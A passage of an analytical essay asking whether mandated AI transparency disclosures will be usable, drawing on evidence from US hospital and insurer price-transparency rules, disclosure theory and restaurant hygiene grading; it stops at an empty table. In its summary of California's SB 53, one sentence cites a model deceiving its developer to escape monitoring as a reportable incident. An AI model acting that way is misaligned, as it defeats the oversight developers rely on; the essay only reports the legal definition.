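# Will mandated AI transparency disclosures be usable or merely voluminous? The evidence from health price transparency

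## What must be published under the health price rules and the AI rules?

A disclosure mandate is a law that requires an organisation to publish or report specified information. Legislators use such laws to change how companies behave without setting prices or licensing products. In theory, customers, rivals and officials will act on what they can see a company doing, and the company will then adjust. US hospitals have had to publish their prices since January 2021, and US health insurers since July 2022. The European Union began to require public summaries of the data behind AI models in August 2025, and California began to require AI safety documents in January 2026. Researchers have had more than five years to study the health rules and barely one to study the AI documents, so evidence from the health rules is a useful guide to what the AI laws may produce.

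### Health prices

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) is the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. It also enforces the Hospital Price Transparency rule (the hospital rule), which covers every licensed US hospital except a few groups that the regulations already treat as compliant. CMS's guide for hospitals, *Hospital Price Transparency* (2026), describes two things that each hospital must post on a public website.

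Hospitals must publish their prices in two forms. The first is a machine-readable file, meant for software rather than patients, that covers every item and service the hospital provides. For each one, it gives the list price, the discounted price for people who pay cash, the rate agreed with each insurer, and the lowest and highest of those rates without the insurers' names. The second is for patients and shows, in plain language, the prices of at least 300 "shoppable" services, which are those a patient can schedule in advance, such as a scan or a colonoscopy. A hospital with fewer than 300 such services must list all of them. Instead of this display, a hospital may offer an online tool that estimates what a particular patient would owe.

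The most valuable entry in the file is the negotiated rate, the price an insurer has agreed to pay a particular hospital or doctor for a service. Each private insurer bargains separately with each American hospital, so the same service can have many prices. To use invented figures, a knee scan might have a list price of $3,000, a cash price of $1,100, and negotiated rates of $900 for one insurer's members and $1,400 for another's. The negotiated rate matters to the insurer or employer that funds the cover. It also matters to many patients, who pay the full rate until they have used up their deductible, the yearly sum a patient pays before the insurance contributes. Hospitals and insurers long treated these rates as commercial secrets.

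Some contracts set the negotiated rate as a percentage of the list price, or by a formula that depends on the patient's diagnosis, instead of as a dollar figure. Since January 2026, hospitals have had to add the median, 10th percentile and 90th percentile of past "allowed amounts" for these rates, and the number of payments behind those figures. An allowed amount is the total an insurer accepted for the service, including the patient's share. The same revision introduced an attestation, a statement by a responsible person that the disclosure is accurate and complete. The hospital must name its chief executive, president or another senior official in the file.

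CMS chooses which hospitals to check by using a program that searches their websites and by reviewing complaints from the public, and it carries out at least 200 full reviews a month. It can issue a warning, demand a corrective plan, or impose a fine and announce it. Since 2022, the maximum fine before adjustment for inflation has been $300 a day for a hospital with 30 beds or fewer and $10 per bed per day for a larger one, up to $5,500 a day, or about $2 million a year. A hospital that gives up its right to a hearing may have its fine reduced by 35%.

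The Transparency in Coverage rule (the insurer rule) requires insurers to publish the same prices from their side of the contract. It applies to nearly all private health plans, except those that predate the 2010 health reform and have changed little since. CMS runs the rule jointly with the Labor and Treasury departments. Each plan must post three price files every month, covering the rates agreed with doctors and hospitals in its network, the amounts it has allowed for care outside the network, and prescription drug prices (CMS, 2025). The agencies enforce the drug file requirement only case by case. Since January 2023, plans have also had to give members an estimate of what a service will cost them, through an online tool or on paper. The maximum fine is $100 a day for each person affected, again before inflation.

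CMS expects published prices to increase competition among hospitals, help patients and employers get a better deal, and lower costs. It wants patients to know roughly what a hospital will charge "long before they get a medical bill". Patients might compare prices and go somewhere cheaper, or employers and insurers might learn what their competitors pay and bargain harder. Patients need a short answer about one procedure, while employers need the whole file in a form that software can compare. In December 2025, the departments themselves reported that the insurers' files were too large and too ambiguous to serve either purpose well, and they proposed revisions.

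### What AI developers must disclose

AI laws mostly concern three kinds of document. A model card describes a model's uses, test results, limits and risks. Developers sometimes call longer versions system cards. A training data summary publicly describes the data used to train a model. An incident report is a notice to an authority or the public that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm.

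What a developer must publish depends on the model and, in some places, on the size of the company. The EU AI Act covers every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, and adds duties for the most powerful ones, those with "systemic risk". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both laws reserve their heaviest duties for large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Another California law, AB 2013, has no size threshold.

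| Law | Who must disclose | What | To whom | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | All providers of general-purpose AI models | Training data summary | The public | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | The same, except most open-source providers | Technical documentation | The EU's AI Office, on request; firms that build on the model | As above | As above |
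| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Reports of serious incidents | The AI Office | 2 August 2025 | As above |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Transparency report for each new model; large developers add risk assessments and a safety framework | The public | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Incident reports within 15 days; large developers add summaries of risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | As above |
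| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI open to Californians | Training data summary | The public | 1 January 2026 | None in the law itself |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Transparency report, with the same additions for large developers | The public | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Incident reports within 72 hours; large developers add summaries of risk from internal use | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | As above |

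Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model providers to publish only a summary of their training data. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that providers must also keep detailed technical documentation and share information with regulators and with downstream users, the firms that build a model into their own products. Providers don't have to make those documents public, so Article 53 gives European citizens an account of what went into a model but no right to see how it performed in tests or what risks its developer found.

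The summary follows a compulsory template. According to the European Commission, a provider must identify itself and the model, give the types and rough size of the training data, list its sources, and describe how it respected copyright and removed illegal content. For data gathered from the web, it must name its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), state when they ran, and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped; small and medium-sized firms list fewer. The template requires less detail about other sources because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. The provider must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market and, if it trains the model further, update it every six months or sooner. The Commission intends the summary for people with "legitimate interests", above all copyright holders, who want to know whether a company used their work.

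The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, has been able to act against missing summaries since 2 August 2026, a year after the duty to publish them took effect. WilmerHale notes that the Commission will not audit the underlying data, though it can respond to complaints and to alerts from a panel of independent experts.

Unlike the template, the EU's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers can sign it as a way to meet other duties in the Act, such as having a copyright policy, but those that don't sign must still comply with the whole Act.

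California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). It requires frontier developers to publish a "transparency report" whenever they release a new or substantially modified model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The basic report need only give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon, could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

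A developer can put all of this in a model card or system card. SB 53 therefore gives legal weight to a document that leading developers already published voluntarily, but it sets no template, whereas CMS specifies the layout of a hospital's price file field by field. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why. SB 53 has no equivalent of the hospitals' attestation, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

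SB 53 requires frontier developers to report incidents to the state rather than publish them. A developer must notify the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it; and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It would probably exclude a chatbot whose bad medical advice led to one death, whereas the EU Act's wider "serious incident" can include a single death. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the public will see only an annual report of anonymised, combined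 information, due from 1 January 2027.

The penalty clause of SB 53 covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it can't be fined under that clause if it does neither.

AB 2013, which California passed in 2024, requires anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since January 2022 to post a high-level summary of its training data. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected it. The law sets no penalty of its own, so any action against a developer would have to rely on other California law.

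New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was tougher in its original version, which allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of SB 53 word for word, including the rules on what a transparency report must contain and on keeping incident reports secret.

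The differences are mostly in supervision. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. Large developers must pay a share of the new office's costs and file a statement every two years naming their main owners, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to file. The office can also write rules that add reporting or publication duties, so New York could later impose a standard format without a new statute. The office's annual reports on incidents are due from January 2028.

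Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights the law's requirement that developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which neither California nor New York demands. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the maximum penalties match New York's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and safety framework duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all of them.

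### Could federal law override the states?

The federal government has not yet pre-empted state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 aimed to restrain them through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband money, as IAPP describes, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the order does not itself pre-empt any state law. Congress has come closer with two drafts that would have suspended state rules, though neither is law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on the House draft, and Stan (2026) described the Senate draft in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The White House has preferred agreements with the industry. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that leading developers have until the end of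 December to hire outside safety auditors under a non-binding accord.

Three more recent federal proposals would go well beyond disclosure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, although the original July version already included model cards, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers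 liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three would displace stronger state laws.

### Who are the documents for?

The public here means people making their own decisions, such as a patient choosing where to have a scan or a parent wondering whether a child should use a chatbot. They have one question and little time. The hospital rule's list of 300 services and the insurers' cost-estimate tools are meant for them. AI law has no close equivalent to those tools. Anyone can read a transparency report, but a parent seems unlikely to choose a chatbot based on its release date and a summary of its developer's biological weapons assessment.

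Regulators can require companies to answer questions and penalize those that don't. Under the health price rules, they mostly check files that anyone can download. The AI Office and the state offices will hold incident reports, technical documentation and internal risk summaries that outsiders cannot see, and these may prove more useful than anything on a public website. But regulators may also leave them unread, and the public would have little way of knowing.

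Professional users read disclosures as part of their work. They include researchers, journalists, copyright lawyers, employers who buy health cover, and software firms choosing which AI model to build on. Some are intermediaries, who collect, clean and interpret disclosures for others. A file too big for a patient to open may suit an intermediary, provided it is complete and in the same format as other companies' files. Europe's training data summary is public, but it is aimed largely at professional users.

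Hospitals and insurers have been publishing for years, and AI developers have started. Will anybody use these documents, or will companies only produce them?

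## When does published information change a decision?

The scholarly debate over whether anyone uses mandatory disclosures began more than a decade before the first hospital price file went online. Two groups of authors have shaped it. Both accept that many disclosure mandates fail, but they disagree about whether better design can help much.

### The case for disclosure

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are the best-known defenders of mandated disclosure. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes how it is meant to work, through an "action cycle". A law compels a company to disclose information. Users notice it, understand it and choose differently. The company then notices the change in its customers' behaviour, works out the cause, and alters its product or practices. Disclosure serves the legislator's purpose only if every step happens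 and the company responds as the legislator intended.

A factory's managers know what the government wants under a pollution limit or tax, but under a disclosure mandate they have to infer from customers and neighbours what, if anything, to change.

Fung and colleagues think the cycle works only when people use the information routinely. It has to reach them when and where they already make the choice, in a form they can absorb, and the benefit of using it must clearly outweigh the trouble. The researchers call such information "embedded". Managers must also treat customers' responses as an ordinary part of running the business.

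In the same paper, a mandate has effects if it changes anyone's behavior, but it is effective only if that change significantly advances the policy's aim. When American factories had to report their toxic emissions, they cut total releases of harmful chemicals. But some may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were more toxic, and others changed only how they estimated their releases.

Medical errors are the paper's main example of failure. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and reported that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. State disclosure schemes achieved little, though patients seemingly had every reason to want those figures. Inspectors often couldn't tell an error from an unavoidable bad outcome without a long investigation. Few people witness an error, so officials struggled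 to check the reports. Patients mostly ignored the report cards and followed the advice of doctors, relatives and friends, and many had little choice because of where they lived or what their insurance covered. Prices are much easier to measure than errors, but patients looking at prices have the same sources of advice and the same limits on their choices.

In "Targeted Transparency in the Information Age", the closing chapter of *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil set out which problems suit disclosure. A lack of information must contribute substantially to the harm, and people must agree on a measure that experts can explain simply. Readers need the will and the means to choose better, and companies need the means to improve. The public must also tolerate uneven results, because some people will act on the information and others won't. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of requiring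 a warning label and leaving the choice to drivers, because it would not accept that children in some places would be exposed to more lead than children in others.

In the chapter, Fung, Graham and Weil recommend standard measures, formats that suit a hurried reader, and substantial fines that officials actually impose. They also favor requiring chief executives to certify the figures, since an executive who has signed for a number is more likely to follow what happens after publication. The attestation in hospital price files is a similar requirement. Fung, Graham and Weil expect progress to be slow. Congress made companies disclose their finances in the 1930s, but the Securities and Exchange Commission did not require uniform accounting standards until the 1970s.

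Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) point out in *Targeting Transparency* that third parties can translate complicated data for other readers, as environmental groups do when they rank polluters. Companies sometimes act before the press or the public has reacted to the figures, as some chemical firms did when they cut their emissions. But a partial mandate can distort behaviour. A hospital that must publish some safety measures may neglect the others, or turn away high-risk patients who would worsen its results.

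### The case against

Mandated disclosure may be the regulatory technique American lawmakers use most often and with the least success, according to *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of the book of the same name. Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, wrote the book with Carl Schneider of the University of Michigan. They think disclosure is popular because companies prefer it to stricter rules and politicians of every persuasion can support giving people information. They also think it can do harm by taking the place of regulation that would have worked.

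Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) that the success of disclosure mandates depends on too many people doing difficult things correctly. Legislators must identify the right information and describe it clearly. Companies must understand the rule and obey it. Readers must then find the document, understand it, and use it to choose well. Much of the article lists ways these steps fail.

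One of their cases is the Clery Act, which requires US colleges to publish crime statistics for students and staff. Colleges must count aggravated assaults by the number of victims but robberies by the number of incidents. One expert who audited colleges said she had never found a campus that complied completely. The reports give totals, not rates, so a reader can't easily compare a large college with a small one. A college that polices its campus well and encourages students to report crimes will record more of them and so look more dangerous. An official who visited dormitories on the day the printed reports arrived found bins full of them.

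Readers have trouble even with accurate documents. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a survey in which fewer than 1% of patients knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon, and a study in which 40% of a mostly college-educated group could not solve a basic probability problem or turn a percentage into a proportion. They don't expect plain language to fix this, because technical terms express complicated ideas compactly. Avoiding them makes a document much longer, and people don't read long documents either.

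Their most original argument is that a person might cope with any one disclosure but can't cope with all of them. Their article follows an imaginary man, Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure the law puts in front of him, from the warning on his toaster to the terms of his daughter's football league, and has little time for anything else. Ben-Shahar's later example is the American mortgage. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau carefully redesigned its loan disclosure, and the new form did well in tests. But at the closing of a real loan, the borrower receives at least 50 forms, which can easily exceed a hundred pages, and no single agency has the power to reduce the total. Ben-Shahar compares readers' attention to a common pasture that gets overgrazed, because each legislator adds disclosures and ignores how they reduce the attention left for everyone else's.

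Ben-Shahar and Schneider direct their argument at standard notices that a company must give to an individual, and they say they don't think information is always useless. Accumulated disclosures strain human attention, so accumulation is a strong objection to consumer notices and a weaker one to a price file that only software will open. Ben-Shahar's remark that if disclosure could work "it would be working now" also seems too quick, since financial reporting took forty years to develop common standards.

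The more important disagreement is over whether intermediaries need mandated disclosure. Ben-Shahar argues that people who digest information for others mostly replace mandated disclosure and don't need it for their work. Fung and colleagues reply, in effect, that journalists and consumer groups can dig things up but can't compel a company to hand them over. The second view looks right for health prices, because nobody outside the contract could look up a negotiated rate while hospitals and insurers kept it secret. Outsiders also can't look up a serious incident that an AI company keeps secret. Ben-Shahar's claim fits products that an outsider can buy and test, and outsiders can learn some facts about an AI model that way. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, draw on both theories to criticise the rules on training data, which outsiders can hardly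 check.

### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

For years, everybody seemed to regard Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades as a success. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display the result of their latest hygiene inspection, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had already been visiting kitchens, but now each restaurant had to put a card in its window with a letter from A to C.

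*What Makes Transparency Work?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009), treats restaurant grade cards as a model of effective transparency. Customers see the grade from the pavement while deciding where to eat, and can easily walk on to another restaurant. Owners see the effect on revenue.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, studies the hygiene grade cards displayed by restaurants in Los Angeles County. Jin and Leslie collected every inspection result in the county from 1996 to 1998, and tax records showing the quarterly revenue of more than 13,000 restaurants. Before the cards, revenue did not respond to hygiene at all. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more, on average, than it would have with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. That could mean kitchens were cleaner,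 or that inspectors had become reluctant to give a B that would drive customers away. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, and found that the cards had reduced them by 20%.

That last figure became famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after Jin and Leslie published. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the adoption debates they identified. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated the cards as an example of simplification that worked, though they later questioned the size of the effect.

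Daniel Ho and colleagues had planned a randomised trial of grading in Seattle, but found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fluctuate so much that a trial would struggle to detect even a 20% fall. They wondered how Los Angeles had produced such a clear result, so they re-examined the Californian data. Jin and Leslie had used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended these to cover 1983 to 2009, and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the state.

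The longer record includes a huge salmonella outbreak in Southern California in the years before the grades, apparently caused by contamination at one large egg ranch. The outbreak peaked around 1994, and cases fell throughout the region as egg producers responded with testing and vaccination. From 1994 to 1999, reported cases per 100,000 people fell from 25.2 to 11.8 in Los Angeles and from 24.8 to 11.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which had no such outbreak to recover from.

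Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied the original statistical model to the other counties of Southern California as though those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and it produced an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles. The model also wrongly assumed that, outside Los Angeles, food poisoning followed the same trend as other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers. When Ho and colleagues removed that assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the benefit of grading disappeared.

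In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, a reply in the same journal, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grade cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. Any benefit should therefore have appeared there first and spread gradually, but the model showed the same fall everywhere in the first quarter of 1998. Illness had also been declining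 since 1994.

Handan-Nader and Ho make the stronger case, and the 20% figure should no longer count as evidence for disclosure. But they never re-examined the findings on revenue and inspection scores, and say they have no evidence against them. So customers probably did respond to the letter grades, which is more than most disclosures achieve. It is less certain that kitchens became cleaner, because the hospital figures were the main evidence that lenient inspectors didn't cause the higher scores. The Transparency Policy Project (2015), which grew out of the work of Fung, Graham and Weil, itself reports Ho's findings of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

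New York City introduced letter grades in 2010. Salmonella infections then fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, according to a study by Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg described in Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). This is encouraging, but the study compares one city with the rest of its state, the same comparison that misled people in Los Angeles. In Fung and colleagues' terms, restaurant grades have had effects, but nobody has yet shown convincingly that they are effective.

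### What is a piece of information worth?

Decision theorists measure how useful information is to someone by comparing what that person would expect to pay when choosing without it with what they would expect to pay when choosing after seeing it.

Value = lowest expected cost without the information − expected cost when choosing after seeing it

In symbols, V = minₐ E[C(a)] − E[minₐ E[C(a) | s]]. Here a is an available choice, C(a) is its cost, s is what the reader sees, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The "min" means picking the choice with the lowest average cost. Costs can include harm as well as money, though harm is harder to quantify. Information is decision-relevant when it can change what a particular person or body does for the better, and V measures the size of that improvement.

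In an invented example, an employer is paying for an operation that two hospitals of equal quality offer. Each hospital is equally likely to charge $20,000 or $50,000, independently of the other, so there are four equally likely cases.

| Hospital A | Hospital B | Average cost if the employer chooses blind | Cost if it sees both prices first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
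| $20,000 | $50,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 |
| $50,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Average of the four | | $35,000 | $27,500 |

Accurate prices are therefore worth $7,500 per operation. The whole gain comes from the two middle rows, where the buyer saves $15,000 each time. If every hospital charged the same price, a buyer would gain nothing from even a perfect price file.

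Now suppose that each published price is right only 75% of the time. A hospital that lists $20,000 will charge $27,500 on average, because one time in four the bill will be $50,000. A hospital that lists $50,000 will charge $42,500 on average. The employer chooses a hospital that lists the lower price whenever there is one, which happens three-quarters of the time, so its average cost is 0.75 × $27,500 + 0.25 × $42,500 = $31,250. The files are now worth $3,750, so errors in a quarter of the prices halve their value. If only half the prices were right, the files would be worth nothing. If fewer than half were right, an employer that relied on the files would pay more on average than one that ignored them.

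If the employee's insurance covers only one of the hospitals, the employer will pay that hospital's price, so even perfect price data would not change this decision.

Reading the files also costs money. If an analyst charges $10,000 to extract the two prices, the employer would spend $10,000 to save $7,500 on one operation. For a hundred operations at the same prices, the same fee would save it $750,000, and even with the unreliable files it would save $375,000.

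The formula covers only the reader's side of the action cycle and takes hospitals' prices as fixed. Advocates of disclosure hope that a hospital will cut its price once it starts losing patients, which would also benefit people who never look at a file. Publication could instead raise prices, if a cheap hospital learns that its rival charges more. It makes sense to start with the reader's side, because a hospital can't lose patients over a price that nobody uses.

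### Five tests

The example suggests five questions to ask about any disclosure, and about a particular reader of it.

- Can the reader find it? A price that the employer never sees saves nothing. The restaurant card does well here because it hangs where the customer is already standing.
- Can the reader compare it? In the example, one hospital's price would actually be as good as two, because the employer already knows that $20,000 is low and $50,000 is high. Real buyers don't. They learn what a low price looks like by setting it beside others, and they will choose wrongly if one hospital's figure includes the surgeon's fee and the other's doesn't.
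- Can the reader trust it? Errors reduce the value steadily, and a reader who doesn't know how common they are can't tell how much weight to give the figure. Inspections, audits, fines and attestations all bear on this test.
- Does it cost less to use than it is worth? The cost includes time and expertise as well as fees, and Chris Consumer's lost evenings belong in it.
- Can the reader act on it? A patient needs another hospital to go to. A regulator needs the power to demand changes, and a firm that builds on an AI model needs a rival model it could use.

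A document that fails the first or last test won't change a decision, however well it does on the others. The result of the fourth test depends most on who is reading, and intermediaries can change it. If one company pays the $10,000 to read the files and sells the result to a hundred patients, it can cover its costs by charging each of them $100. Each patient then gains $7,400 on average from a file that would have cost too much to read alone.

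## Why were the health price files hard to use, and have revised rules fixed them?

The employer in the invented example could see both hospitals' prices before choosing. With real price files, somebody has to assemble that comparison first, and for several years even professional researchers struggled to do it. CMS has since changed the required contents of hospital files twice, in 2024 and 2026. In October 2026, CMS and the Labor and Treasury departments also finalised changes to the insurer rule. Hospital files are now easier to find and more uniform, but their prices are still hard to compare because hospitals and insurers write complicated contracts. The revised insurer rule is only two months old.

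### Finding one price in an insurer's files

An employer in Dallas might want to know what each big insurer pays the local hospitals for a knee replacement. On its page *Use of Pricing Information Published under the Transparency in Coverage Final Rule*, CMS warns that people may need special technology to download and read the insurers' files, and says it expects software developers to process them for everyone else. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, learned how much work that involves when its analysts tried to open more than 20 index files and negotiated rate files between February and September 2024, as it reported in *Technical Challenges with Private Health Insurance Price Transparency Data* (2025).

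The employer first has to find the files by visiting each insurer's site, because no central collection exists. Employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, instead of buying insurance, may post files on their own sites or leave that to the company that administers the plan. Nobody can easily confirm that they have found every file.

An insurer may put several plans with the same rates into one file, but it must then publish an index that lists the plans and the web addresses of their files. One insurer's index covered more than 1,800 plans in a single state, many of them run for particular employers. One of those plans had more than 300 files of negotiated rates. Downloading them by hand, at a minute each, would take more than five hours.

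Many downloads failed. Some links led to error messages for a missing file, denied permission, or a server failure. Other addresses contained the month and stopped working when the insurer posted the next month's files, so a program that worked in February needed new addresses in March. Insurers don't have to keep old versions, so if a page stays down for a whole month, that month's prices may be permanently lost.

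Some insurers make users fetch files through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. One insurer moved its files from its website to an API with a speed limit, and fetching them all one after another could take weeks. Another insurer allows no more than three files at a time. A better API could help a lot by letting users request a single price and receive only that. The departments considered requiring APIs in 2020 but estimated that they would cost insurers far more than files would.

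The employer then has to open the downloaded files. Some insurers warn that a single file may be as large as a terabyte, about twice the storage of an ordinary computer. The rule does not allow spreadsheets or PDFs, because those are proprietary formats. Most files use JSON, a text format that stores entries inside other entries. For example, the entry for a service contains a list of prices, and each price contains the groups of doctors and hospitals it applies to. This keeps the files smaller, but a program has to unpack the layers into rows and columns before anyone can compare prices. Programs usually read huge files a piece at a time, but some insurers wrote the entire file as one line, which prevents this.

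Insurers also labeled fields inconsistently. A program looking for the field "plan_name" missed it in files where the insurer had typed "PLN_NME", "plan_nm" or "Plan_name". Some insurers spelled the field correctly but gave the plan's name as "q" or "EIN" (the abbreviation for an employer's tax number). Each error takes seconds to correct by hand, but nobody can check thousands of files that way, and a program needs a rule for every variant.

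Even a clean table often doesn't show which hospital charges which price, because the files identify doctors and hospitals only by a national provider number and a tax number. To get names and locations, the employer must match those numbers against another database, such as the federal register of providers, whose addresses may be out of date. Some insurers include the provider details in the price file, while others put them in a separate file, whose link can also fail.

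Some of the prices are percentages. If a contract pays a hospital a share of whatever it bills, the insurer may publish only that share. Suppose one hospital bills $50,000 for an operation and gets 60% of it, while another bills $80,000 and gets 50%. The insurer pays $30,000 to the first and $40,000 to the second, but the second looks cheaper to a reader who sees only the percentages. When insurers paid a group of doctors a fixed monthly sum per patient, readers couldn't tell whether the published sum was for the whole group or for each doctor.

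The analysts tested only about twenty files, in 2024. But Payerset, a company whose business is processing these files, told the analysts that several of the same obstacles persisted.

### Ghost rates

A ghost rate is a listed price for a service that the provider would never perform. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a dental provider with a listed price of $0 for a knee replacement.

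Ghost rates come from the way insurers write contracts. An insurer typically offers most providers the same fee schedule for every service it covers, and providers bargain for higher fees on the services they expect to bill. A dentist bargains over crowns and fillings but not knee replacements, so the standard fee for knee replacements stays in the contract. The 2020 version of the insurer rule required insurers to publish all applicable rates for covered services, so insurers were complying when they listed a dentist's rate for knee replacements.

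Most of the data may consist of rates for services that the provider is unlikely to perform. When the departments proposed their revisions, they cited an analysis in which 73% of hematologists' rates were for 500 billing codes they were unlikely to use (Bloomberg Law, *Medical Price Transparency Rule Simplifies Data, Excludes Drugs*, 2026). David Muhlestein, who runs the company Simple Healthcare and studies the files, says such rates make up more than 90% of all the data, and mentions a psychiatrist with a negotiated rate for heart surgery (McCrear, *CMS Moves TIC Reporting to Quarterly, Sets Drug File Timeline*, 2026). The first figure covers one specialty and the second covers all the data, and both depend on where the analyst draws the line between unlikely and impossible services.

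Ghost rates make the files much bigger and distort averages. Suppose one insurer pays four hospitals $30,000, $32,000, $34,000 and $36,000 for a knee replacement, an average of $33,000. If the file also lists six dentists and psychiatrists whose contracts include the insurer's standard $18,000 fee for the procedure, the average falls to $24,000 and the median to $18,000. The cheapest hospital then looks 25% more expensive than average, and an employer that used the average as a bargaining target would be asking for a price no hospital has accepted. If the standard fee were higher than what hospitals receive, the average would be too high instead.

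An analyst can delete every $0 rate with one command. The $18,000 rates are harder to remove because they look like real prices. An analyst must first match every provider number against another database to find out which ones belong to dentists.

The files also lack prices that they should contain. McCrear reports that Muhlestein and Yash Pathak examined the 2025 files of Aetna, Cigna and UnitedHealthcare and found that prices for doctors and hospital outpatient care were generally more complete, while prices for inpatient stays were often sparse. Inpatient stays are among the most expensive things an employer pays for. Deleting ghost rates would not fill those gaps.

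### The $2,537 joint replacement

The Congressional Research Service compared prices at three Dallas hospitals using November 2024 data from Payerset. Payerset had already organised the raw files and matched the provider numbers. The prices are for one billing category, made up mainly of hip and knee replacements with major complications.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
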